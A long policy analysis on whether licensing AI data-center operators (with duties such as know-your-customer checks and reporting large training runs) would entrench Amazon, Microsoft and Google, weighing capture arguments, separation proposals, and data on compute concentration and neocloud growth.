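# Whether licensing AI data-center operators would entrench the largest cloud companies

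## What an operator license would require, and of whom

An operator license would be a government permission to run AI data centers above a set size. The holder would have continuing duties, such as checking who its customers are and reporting very large training runs, and the government could withdraw the license if the holder neglected them. Supporters and critics of the idea both start from the fact that the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, which few companies can provide. Critics suspect that the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), would absorb new rules more easily than smaller rivals and so gain a stronger hold on the market.

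No government has yet tried such a license at the frontier, so the evidence on its effects is indirect.

### Why data centers

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as GPUs. Few developers can afford to buy and house that many, so most rent them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this puts compute providers in a useful position between governments and AI developers, similar to that of banks in the policing of money laundering. Inspectors can find a hall full of chips, its owner can keep people out, and anyone with access can count the chips, all of which is harder to do with the other ingredients of a model. Each provider also serves several developers and already knows which of them use enough compute to matter.

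Providers can also shut off a customer's access to rented chips at any moment. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with exporting chips, because nobody can recall a chip or control its use once a company ships it abroad.

Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs need chips in one physical place, but Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. A license for a single building could miss a run like that. Heim and colleagues avoid this by focusing on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers. They also include companies that use their chips only for themselves, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling a training run internal.

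### The duties

A license would probably start with security requirements. Operators hold model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Heim and colleagues want physical and cybersecurity measures in proportion to that risk, and they note that American data centers handling health or defense data already have to take mandatory precautions. They add that customers of a large provider benefit from its economies of scale in security. Those economies improve safety, but they also put a small provider at a disadvantage if it has to match the same level of security.

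The next requirement is customer identification, often called know-your-customer or KYC, in which the operator establishes who a customer is, and who owns it, before renting it compute. A fairly concrete version appears in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate that December. Providers would have had to collect the customer's name, internet address (if any), place of use and beneficial owner, keep the records, and report customers who might threaten national security. The bill applied these checks only to foreign customers, but a provider has to learn something about every customer to know which ones are foreign. Egan and Heim would limit the burden differently, by applying the scheme only above a threshold of total computation.

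The operator would then record large training runs and report some of them. Most of the raw material sits in its billing system. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into computation:

operations ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the work achieves. For example, 20,000 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, running for 60 days at 40% utilization, would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is a little under half of the 10^26 threshold that American bills have used to define a frontier model. Heim and colleagues distinguish the duty to record from the duty to report. In many cases, they would have operators keep the records and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. Reports would be automatic in cases like a very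 large run.

A fourth duty is to verify what customers declare. Heim and colleagues think that operators could probably tell training from inference (the everyday running of a finished model) and measure how much compute a job used without reading the customer's code. But operators cannot currently confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without direct access to code and data. Customers can also split a run among several operators so that none sees all of it. Egan and Heim propose cooperation between providers and with government, along with guidance on what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

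A license could also require the operator to cut off a customer that broke the rules or, in a stricter version, one that lacked its own license as an AI developer. The regulator could decide when to do this and leave the operator to carry it out. If the operator decided instead, a hyperscaler could have to rule on a developer that competes with its own models or with those of a close partner, as OpenAI is to Microsoft and Anthropic is to Amazon and Google.

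The requirements described so far could be imposed without a license, through ordinary regulation enforced by fines. A license adds inspection and renewal. The operator must satisfy an official before it opens and again at intervals, and it may have to close if it fails. Heim and colleagues say a government could enforce security rules by chartering or registration, and they compare this to American banks, which cannot take federally insured deposits without a charter. The difference matters greatly for competition because a late approval, unlike a fine, can leave a new company paying for chips that it is not yet allowed to rent out.

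### Who would need one

Such a license could cover four kinds of operator. Amazon is a typical hyperscaler: its cloud division sells many computing services besides AI, and the company also trains its own models. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out accelerators for AI work. Sakura Internet is a regional provider, a Japanese hosting company that rents accelerators mainly to customers in Japan. The fourth kind is universities, such as the University of Texas at Austin. Its Texas Advanced Computing Center runs supercomputers for academic researchers, who mostly apply for time instead of buying it.

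The same duty would affect each of them differently. A neocloud with a handful of enormous customers can identify them quickly. A hyperscaler has far more customers but already has systems to check them. A university knows its researchers but may have no compliance office to prepare for an inspection. Many regional providers and universities might fall below the capacity threshold, the size at which duties begin, and so have no duties.

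The operator can also be hard to identify. CoreWeave has run chips in buildings leased from another company, Core Scientific, and has rented much of its capacity to Microsoft, which has its own customers. The landlord, the owner of the chips and the company that sells to the final customer are then three different firms. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill placed the duty to report a facility on the data center and the duty to identify customers on whoever sold the cloud service. Both CoreWeave and Microsoft would have been sellers in such a chain. A license would need a rule for these cases, or else two companies would do the same checks and each would assume that the other had done them properly.

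### What would count as entrenchment

Heim and colleagues expect measures like theirs to have only a limited effect on competition, because the measures would apply only to operators of large AI infrastructure and customers with very expensive workloads. They leave the detailed analysis to others. Any such analysis has to specify what it is comparing, and with what.

Entrenchment here means that the hyperscalers hold a larger or safer share of frontier compute than they would hold without the license. Their share just before the license began may be a poor baseline, because it could have changed anyway. If their share falls from 70% to 60% in the five years after the license starts, but neoclouds would have pushed it down to 50% without the license, then the license has entrenched them by ten percentage points. Similarly, a rise from 60% to 65% is no evidence against the license if chip shortages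 or cheap borrowing would have caused the same rise without it.

Share of compute is the most direct measure, though the answer depends on whether one counts the chips a company owns or the chips it controls. A neocloud may own a cluster and have leased the whole of it to a hyperscaler. (How much of the market the hyperscalers hold today is a matter for a later section.)

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. If a hyperscaler has 50% of a market and two neoclouds have 30% and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. The merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the smaller neocloud fails to get a license and closes, and half of its business goes to each survivor, the shares become 60% and 40% and the index rises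 to 5,200. If the two neoclouds instead merge to share the cost of compliance, the index rises almost as much, to 5,000, but the hyperscaler's share stays at 50%. A rise in the index therefore doesn't show whether the hyperscalers benefited, so the individual shares should be reported with it.

Entry and exit matter to the word "safer" in the definition because a hyperscaler's market share can stay level even as potential competitors stop entering the market. Useful signs would be the number of new operators that cross the threshold each year, the number that sell their businesses, and any cluster of companies that stop growing just below the threshold.

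Prices are harder to interpret. The natural measure is the hourly rent for an accelerator, compared within the same chip model because rents fall as newer chips arrive. A rise after licensing could mean that the hyperscalers had gained the power to charge more, or equally that every operator was passing on the same compliance cost in a market as competitive as before. Profit margins would help distinguish these explanations if companies published them for accelerators alone.

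None of these measures provides the missing comparison by itself. A researcher could compare operators just above the threshold with those just below it, or a country that has the license with a similar one that doesn't. In both designs, however, customers who leave a licensed operator may move to an unlicensed one in the comparison group, which would make the gap between the groups overstate the harm.

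### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to license data-center operators as gatekeepers of frontier training. China requires companies that sell data-center services to hold a telecommunications license, but that license covers hosting in general. The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide the models.

The United States came closest to a customer-identification rule in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed one under Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and no final version appears to have followed.

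Two bills of the same period would have applied directly to operators, though neither amounted to a full operator license. California's SB 1047, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required operators of computing clusters to run know-your-customer checks and to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The U.S. Senate bill covered data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed. Its sponsors included a statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

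Since then lawmakers have mostly turned to developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, which are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Newsom's newest plan would add baseline standards for developers and an emergency power to shut AI down, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A data-center operator might well have to carry out the shutdown, but the plan as reported does not specify who would.

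*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three leading federal bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime for releasing models, not for operating data centers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place duties on "frontier labs", including safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency rules, according to a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Neither the release nor the article mentions a duty on compute providers in either bill, though such summaries can leave out minor clauses. One provision of the SAFE draft might affect operators later. According to Hashim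 and colleagues, the regulator could make companies keep to limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, and operators' billing records would be an obvious way to check how much a company had used.

A possible exception is a package from Senator Mark Warner, which the law firm King & Spalding describes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* as mandatory federal oversight of frontier models and the data centers that support them. Oversight could mean anything from a security audit to something close to a license. The package's central proposal, early access for the National Security Agency, would apply to the companies that provide the models.

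Of the three leading bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest about who would have which duties. Its July 2026 text covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties that depend on revenue and on spending on AI development. It would license only the independent organizations that would assess the largest developers, and its definitions include no category for compute providers. Google would almost certainly have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit and an outside assessment, because it trains frontier models. CoreWeave, which rents out the chips for such models, would have no duties under the bill unless it trained one itself.

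## Three positions on whether a license would entrench the hyperscalers

Writers disagree about how regulating compute providers would affect competition. Some expect it to strengthen the hyperscalers. Others think that rules for only the very largest operators would hardly change the market. A few want the government to regulate cloud companies in order to weaken the hyperscalers' hold on the market. Most of these writers were discussing customer identification, cloud security rules or a new federal law for the whole cloud industry rather than an operator license, so some of their arguments apply to licensing better than others.

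### The case that it would entrench them

Some of the cost of holding a license doesn't depend on how many chips the holder runs. An operator needs a security plan, screening software and someone to deal with inspectors whether it has 10,000 accelerators or a million, and the smaller operator must recover that cost from a hundredth of the chips. Walden and Michels (2022) make this point about European cybersecurity law in *Getting Critical*, a legal chapter that Microsoft helped to fund. They warn that extra duties on cloud providers could entrench market concentration because larger operators bear regulatory costs most easily, though they offer this only as a possibility.

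The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, objected on similar grounds to the customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department had proposed that January. It estimated far higher costs than the department had, but its more interesting claim was that smaller providers would face "far greater legal risk", although the wording of the rule was the same for everyone. The rule required providers to run a "risk-based" identification program without specifying what would satisfy an inspector, and violations carried civil penalties of up to $250,000 each. A company with a large legal department can check every customer, even where the rule may not require it, but a small company can't afford to and has to guess which checks are needed.

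The coalition also pointed to a problem for resellers, which rent capacity from a larger provider and sell it on. The proposed rule put duties on both, so the larger provider might need the names and payment details of the reseller's customers. Resellers guard that information closely, and the larger provider may well sell a competing service.

The coalition is an interested party, and it was attacking a much broader rule than a frontier license. It feared that the rule's definitions would cover blog hosts and virtual private networks, whereas a license with a high capacity threshold would exempt most of its members. Its point about vague standards still applies to any operator above the threshold with a small staff, which could easily include a young neocloud.

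Licensing also depends on officials' judgment. An official who approves an operator that later loses model weights will get the blame, while one who turns away a sound newcomer may never hear about it. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer companies with a long record. Heim and colleagues mention that financial and aerospace regulators consider track records when deciding how much oversight a company needs, and a new operator has no record. The Commerce proposal left similar room for discretion. It allowed exemptions for providers with good programs against abuse, but the coalition complained that it gave no timetable for decisions and no guidance on how a company could get or lose an exemption. A hyperscaler with a Washington office would probably handle such a process more easily than a company with two lawyers. But a long record can include failures, and officials may hold those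 against an incumbent.

Somebody also has to write the standards, and here the argument draws on the economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which the government then designs and runs mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought one of the main things an industry wants from the state is control over the entry of rivals. For example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run a major American airline, had not let in any new ones since its creation in 1938. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

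An article in ProMarket (2021), an online magazine about competition, says Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain why an industry would win when its customers have far more votes. A few producers, each with a lot at stake, can organize and pay for lobbying, and they know the subject well. The customers are numerous and each loses only a little, so few of them bother to learn about the rule. Frontier compute fits this description closely, since only a few companies supply it and most voters have never heard of it.

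Licensing could favor the largest cloud companies even if nobody acts improperly. Only a handful of companies know how to secure a building with 100,000 accelerators, so a regulator should consult them. Egan and Heim want the government to design its customer-identification scheme with industry and to review the threshold in close consultation with it. Heim and colleagues say that security rules should take account of what large providers already do. Both suggestions are sensible, but if the standard is based on what Amazon and Microsoft already do, they will comply immediately while everyone else has to rebuild.

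Microsoft asked for rules of this kind in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called for customer identification and for licensing the data centers that run highly capable models. Egan and Heim cite Microsoft's support as a sign that large providers can manage the duties. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology blog Interconnected, read it differently. Shortly before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Xu wrote that he was not surprised to see Microsoft and OpenAI promoting the idea, because regulation would benefit them as incumbents. He expected less room for new cloud companies, except those with a powerful backer, as CoreWeave has in the chip designer Nvidia. The two readings are compatible, because Microsoft can manage a duty easily and still gain from it if its rivals find it expensive.

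Xu also cited a talk by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who used examples from telecommunications and pharmaceuticals to warn about the AI rules that Sam Altman of OpenAI and others were then promoting. Critics of AI licensing have mostly focused on licenses for models and their developers, but a more recent complaint, from Texas, concerns data centers. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data-center projects waiting to connect to the state's power grid before any more could go ahead, and some of the industry's largest companies responded with enthusiasm. Texas Policy Research's *Could Abbott’s Data Center Directive Wall Off Competition?* asks whether the state is building a regulatory wall that the largest companies can climb fairly easily. Although the audit concerns electricity rather than dangerous models, and companies may praise a governor's policy for many reasons, this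 is a case of large operators welcoming a check that new projects must pass before entering the market.

Stigler's claim is too strong as he stated it. Another article in ProMarket, written for the fiftieth anniversary of his paper, lists overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses. The customer-identification rule also fits the theory poorly. President Trump first ordered such a rule in January 2021, and two of the best-known companies in AI supported the idea, but almost six years later the United States still appears to have no final version. This may be partly because the industry was divided, with the small hosts opposing what Microsoft wanted.

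This objection does not defeat a weaker version of the argument. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that some regulations do more good than harm but thinks they can still reduce competition. For instance, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the expense much more easily than small innovators. He makes a similar point about American bank rules after 2010. On this view, the hyperscalers could gain from a well-meant license they had no part in writing.

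The last step concerns customers. A developer that rents chips for a months-long training run could lose a great deal if the regulator suspended the operator halfway through, so it may prefer the operator whose license looks safest. Suppose a developer plans to rent $200 million of compute and would lose $100 million if a suspension interrupted the run. If it puts the chance of suspension at 3% for a neocloud and 1% for a hyperscaler, choosing the neocloud adds $2 million in expected losses, which a 1% discount would offset. If it puts the neocloud's chance at 20%, the discount would have to be nearly 10%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that customers wouldn't leave the smaller operators over a slight difference in risk. They would need to believe that the regulator was likely to treat those operators much more harshly, or that the operators were much more likely to break the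 rules.

### The case that a narrow license would change little

Egan and Heim think the regulatory burden of their scheme would probably be low, because few companies would bear it. They propose to start the threshold at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. When they wrote, this would have covered only a few customers at a few American providers. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and argue that a provider with customers on that scale can afford to identify them. They also expect this information to be easy to get, since a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on compute has already given its bank the names of its directors and owners.

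The argument applies equally to a threshold on the size of the data center. The 2024 Senate bill's threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10^15 each. The chips alone would cost $3 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. If we also assume that a license has a fixed cost of $10 million a year, the annual cost would be about a third of one percent of the price of the chips. An operator that can raise $3 billion can surely afford a compliance department.

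A high threshold is a good answer to the coalition's worry about small hosting companies, but a weaker one for neoclouds, the companies most likely to take frontier business from the hyperscalers. Egan and Heim's examples of well-resourced providers were Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle, none of which is a neocloud. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that by 2025 the neocloud CoreWeave had OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as customers. Its market value that May was about $48 billion, roughly a fortieth of a hyperscaler's. A company that size can pay for compliance, but a high threshold doesn't settle whether it would pay proportionately more than Microsoft, or whether the difference would be large enough to lose it customers.

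The burden of a license could also be small at first and then spread to companies that find it harder to bear. Egan and Heim expect more customers to cross their threshold as training runs get bigger, and they say the government may have to lower it if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. A capacity threshold that stayed at 10^20 would reach smaller operators as chips improved, because 20,000 accelerators would be enough to meet it if each were five times as fast. Heim and colleagues add that records of use below the threshold could help catch customers who split a run among several providers, which would be a reason to extend some duties to smaller operators. Egan and Heim want regular reviews of the threshold, which could also raise it, though there is no guarantee that they would.

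In a related argument about the cloud companies' customers, Xu writes in Interconnected that few AI start-ups have the resources to deal with questions about who uses their services and from which countries. If the cloud companies did the checking, they would spare the start-ups a heavy burden. Heim and colleagues add that the regulator could use the providers' records to identify the few largest AI companies and leave the rest alone.

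That may well be true, but a benefit to start-ups that rent chips doesn't help start-ups that rent them out, and the second group could disappear while the first flourished. Operators might also pass the cost of licensing on in the hourly price. If licensing left fewer operators in the market, start-ups that rent chips would have fewer suppliers to choose from, which could cost them more than they had saved on paperwork.

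Another of Xu's reasons for putting the duties on clouds is that there are so few of them. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while Xu's list of the clouds that mattered for AI is Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and "a few upstarts" such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, few enough for a regulator to get to know. The hyperscalers also have practice satisfying the auditors of large banks, whose systems they already host. Xu admits that his proposal would make the biggest companies bigger and that he has no good solution to this. He still supports it, in effect accepting some concentration in exchange for rules that a government can enforce.

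Easier oversight may not require entrenching the hyperscalers. Inspection is easy when there are few operators, whether or not they are hyperscalers. An inspector can visit ten companies of equal size as easily as ten companies of which three own almost everything. The high cost of frontier data centers will probably keep the number of operators low whatever the government does. Ease of oversight is therefore a reason to put duties on operators, but only a weak reason to tolerate a larger share for the biggest of them.

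Large operators can also be hard to oversee. American agencies already authorize cloud services through the FedRAMP program. Ramzanali describes how Microsoft relied partly on staff in China to support one authorized product that the Defense Department and other agencies used. This went on for nearly a decade before journalists reported it. Microsoft had plenty of compliance staff and a formal approval, and the government still missed something it would have wanted to know.

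A regulator may also find it hard to punish such a company. According to Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), a minor failure at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025 took down WhatsApp, Reddit and Snapchat and kept some people out of their bank accounts. An official who withdrew Amazon's license would deliberately cause a similar disruption. The official could avoid most of the damage by closing only the halls that train AI models, if Amazon kept these separate from its other services. Even so, a neocloud would find the threat of closure more believable than Amazon would. This difference would help the hyperscalers even if every operator faced the same rules, and it grows with their market share. Having so few companies also creates a political problem, because by Olson's reasoning the seven that are easy to inspect can also easily organize.

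### The case that it could restrain them

Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, argues that cloud computing has become a utility. Like power companies, cloud providers produce their service in remote buildings and deliver it over a network to customers who can't easily do without it. The industry tends toward a few big suppliers because data centers are expensive to build and cheaper to run on a large scale, and because customers find it hard to switch providers. If he is right, the hyperscalers' position is fairly secure without any license, and the question is whether regulation could weaken it.

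He particularly worries that the hyperscalers sell compute to companies that they also invest in, buy from and compete with. He reports that the Federal Trade Commission found that one hyperscaler had moved a start-up back in the line for scarce chips to supply a large AI partner. A customer in that position has little recourse, because the other hyperscalers have partners of their own.

His first remedy is structural separation, which means forbidding a company to own two lines of business that create a conflict of interest. Twelve months after becoming law, his sample bill would bar any company that rents out computing infrastructure from owning a business that sells AI models, AI applications or finished software. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations. Amazon would have to give up its cloud division, and the two resulting companies could not share directors or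 staff. Congress has required such separations before, including between railroads and coal mining in 1906 and between banks and securities dealing in 1933. AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* describes a wider range of separations, some of which would stop chip designers from investing in AI developers or large technology companies from owning data centers.

Separation would not directly reduce anyone's share of compute, because Amazon's cloud division would own the same data centers after leaving the company. The division would lose access to Amazon's money and its reason to favor Amazon's AI models over its customers' models. This might make its market share less secure, but any decline would come later, if at all.

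Ramzanali's other remedies would make it easier for customers to switch providers. His neutrality rules would require providers to serve lawful customers and to treat "similarly situated" ones equally in price, access and quality. They would forbid several practices that now discourage customers from leaving, including free credits for start-ups, discounts for promising to spend a certain amount, and fees for moving data out. Providers would also have to publish their policies on discounts and on who gets scarce chips first, and a separate set of rules would require them to transfer a customer's data to a competitor free of charge. These measures could well move business to neoclouds and regional providers. They are weaker for frontier AI because the equal-treatment rule covers only "similarly situated" customers. A developer that rents 100,000 accelerators for two years is hardly in the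 same situation as a start-up that wants 500 for a month, and a hyperscaler could use that difference to defend a good deal of favoritism.

The same rules would bind the hyperscalers' rivals. Ramzanali opposes exempting small providers because he thinks small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and new entrants should meet the same standards. The membership of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition suggests that at least some small businesses do take part. A ban on discounts for committed spending might also hurt neoclouds, which rely on long contracts with a few big customers. Ramzanali's sample bill would also count a company as a cloud provider if it had enough influence over one to affect its strategy, so an AI developer with that kind of stake in a neocloud would have to give up either the stake or its AI development.

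None of this requires a license. Ramzanali points out that American cloud companies face no restriction on entry today, and he drafts his rules as ordinary law. He wants cloud companies to identify their customers, and notes that the second Trump administration has suggested support for this. But he would drop the Commerce Department's proposed requirement to report the training of large models, and his rules exclude computing that a company runs only for itself. His bill would therefore do a lot about competition but give the government little information about who is training which models.

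Heim and colleagues come closer to combining the two aims. They suggest that the government might license compute providers, as some governments license operators of critical infrastructure. They worry about cases where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Both would gain from rapid progress, so both would have a reason to report falsely, and the regulator could not rely on one to check the other. Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny in these cases, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. A provider might have to follow those rules to keep its license or to keep buying the newest chips. They also mention using antitrust law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude.

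Supporters of these license conditions mainly want honest reporting, but they also want fair access to compute. The same conditions would help a neocloud compete for customers. A license could achieve what a fine could not, because a hyperscaler can treat a fine as a cost of doing business but would have to take a license condition more seriously if it believed the regulator would act.

### Who would write the conditions?

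Amazon, Microsoft and Google would lobby over these conditions at least as hard as over any other part of a license. If large companies can shape a security standard to suit themselves, they could presumably do the same to a rule on equal treatment.

Ramzanali's partial answer is to write the separation into the law itself with a fixed date. He insists that the duty to separate should not depend on agency action, whereas some earlier bills on digital platforms would have let the Federal Trade Commission decide case by case which companies had a conflict of interest. Under his proposal, an agency would still decide which product categories a cloud company must give up, and the hyperscalers could lobby it over where each of their hundreds of products belongs. But they would have less to influence once the law passed, because the agency could not cancel the separation by doing nothing.

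It doesn't help get the rule passed, however. The House antitrust subcommittee investigated digital markets in 2020 and took up several bipartisan bills, but Congress passed none of them. Ramzanali says political will is lacking because cloud infrastructure is invisible to most voters, while the industry is worth three quarters of a trillion dollars. That explanation fits Stigler's theory that regulation tends to favor concentrated industries over the wider public.

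The neutrality and data-transfer rules are more vulnerable to hyperscaler influence and changes of government. An agency would have to decide repeatedly which products must work together and which discounts are unfair, and the hyperscalers would have experts at every meeting. A new government can also repeal or restore the rules. The Federal Communications Commission required broadband providers to treat internet traffic equally in 2015, repealed the requirement in 2017 and restored it in 2024. A court struck down the restored rule in 2025.

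Railroad regulation supports both sides. Ramzanali cites the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 as a precedent for separation because it limited railroads' ownership of trucking companies. But the act also required new trucking companies to get federal permission to operate, and for decades existing companies used that requirement to keep out competitors. Congress can evidently restrain a powerful industry, so capture is not inevitable, but the same law can also create a barrier to entry.

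The main danger in using a license to restrain the hyperscalers is that the license could easily outlast its conditions. If Congress passed both and the agency weakened the rule on equal treatment five years later, new operators would still need permission to open, but the hyperscalers would no longer have to give anything up in return. A law could reduce this risk by making the license lapse if the conditions do. Otherwise, it would be safer to pass the competition rules separately, as Ramzanali proposes, and to judge the license on its value for safety.

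### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts. One is which companies would be above the threshold. If they were only the three hyperscalers and the AI developers that build data centers for their own use, the license would put no neocloud at a disadvantage, and Egan and Heim would be largely right for as long as the threshold held. If half a dozen neoclouds were above it, their costs and treatment under the license would matter a great deal. Another is whether neoclouds are already eroding the hyperscalers' share of frontier compute. The public-utility case is much stronger if that share is stable.

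The entrenchment argument depends on a large part of the cost of compliance being the same for companies of any size. If most of it grows with the number of customers or buildings, a neocloud with five customers might even have an advantage over Amazon. How long officials take, and whether they approve a known company faster than a new one, may matter more than the money. Vague rules would make both problems worse, but the people drafting a license can control how clear the rules are.

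The dispute about capture is harder to settle in advance because it concerns how officials and companies would behave over many years. The best available evidence comes from other industries on which governments imposed similar duties. The relevant outcomes are whether smaller firms left, whether thresholds stayed where legislators had set them, and whether conditions meant to restrain the largest firms survived.

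## How concentrated frontier compute already is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in 61% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the research firm Synergy reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3%, and CoreWeave had 2%.

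The three hyperscalers' combined share rose slowly until this year. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* still shows 63% in the last quarter of 2025, so the drop to 61% came in 2026. Rounding could account for part of this small drop. Over the year, Google gained three points, while Amazon lost three and Microsoft one. Because the whole market grew by 55%, all three sold far more than before. Their combined sales rose by roughly $35 billion a quarter, more than nine times CoreWeave's entire revenue.

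Much of this money pays for websites, storage and databases, which a license for AI data-center operators would not affect. Ownership of accelerators is a closer measure of what the license would cover.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The share of the three hyperscalers alone is lower. Google held about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together held about 5%.

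To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million. These are estimates from company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports, and they leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's newsletter gave a different figure for the five companies' share, about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight percentage points in two years.

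Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated up to the end of 2025, and cloud revenue became slightly less concentrated after that. These findings are compatible because Epoch AI's published ownership series stops just before the hyperscalers' revenue share began to fall. Ownership figures for 2026 might show neoclouds catching up or hyperscalers still buying chips faster than anyone else.

The two measures would differ even for the same quarter. Google has a larger share of the chips than of cloud revenue because it uses many of them for its own models, search engine and advertising, and Synergy counts only what a company sells. Meta owns a great many accelerators but has no cloud business, while Anthropic has 2% of cloud revenue but hardly any chips of its own. The measures also treat resale differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents out compute it gets from neoclouds.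 Microsoft books those sales, but Epoch AI counts the chips as the neoclouds'.

### Who trains frontier models on them

Most of the world's accelerators do not work on frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | Main source of the chips |
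|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Its own data centers |

These are middle estimates with wide margins (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million). They add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world total.

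A little over half of the 6.1 million belongs to DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use chips their parent companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the rest. An independent operator has little chance of winning DeepMind's business from Google, but it can bid for OpenAI's. The competition that a license could affect is therefore largely for the business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

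Anthropic and OpenAI may soon matter even more. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel 2026), a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Dylan Patel discuss a forecast that the two companies will reach a majority by outbidding everyone else, because they earn more from each chip. They had about 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, so their share would have to more than triple in three years. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' share to rise, but gives no date. If it does rise to a majority, these buyers of compute could have more bargaining power than the hyperscalers.

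### The growth of the neoclouds

CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168% from a year earlier. Its backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet delivered, was about $132.5 billion, according to its results release as reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is about ten times the revenue the company expects for all of 2026.

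CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, still has a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put its active capacity at 850 megawatts. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for its 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If CoreWeave's mix of chips was similar, it had a little under 800,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of the world total. This rough conversion suggests that CoreWeave had less than a fifth of Google's compute.

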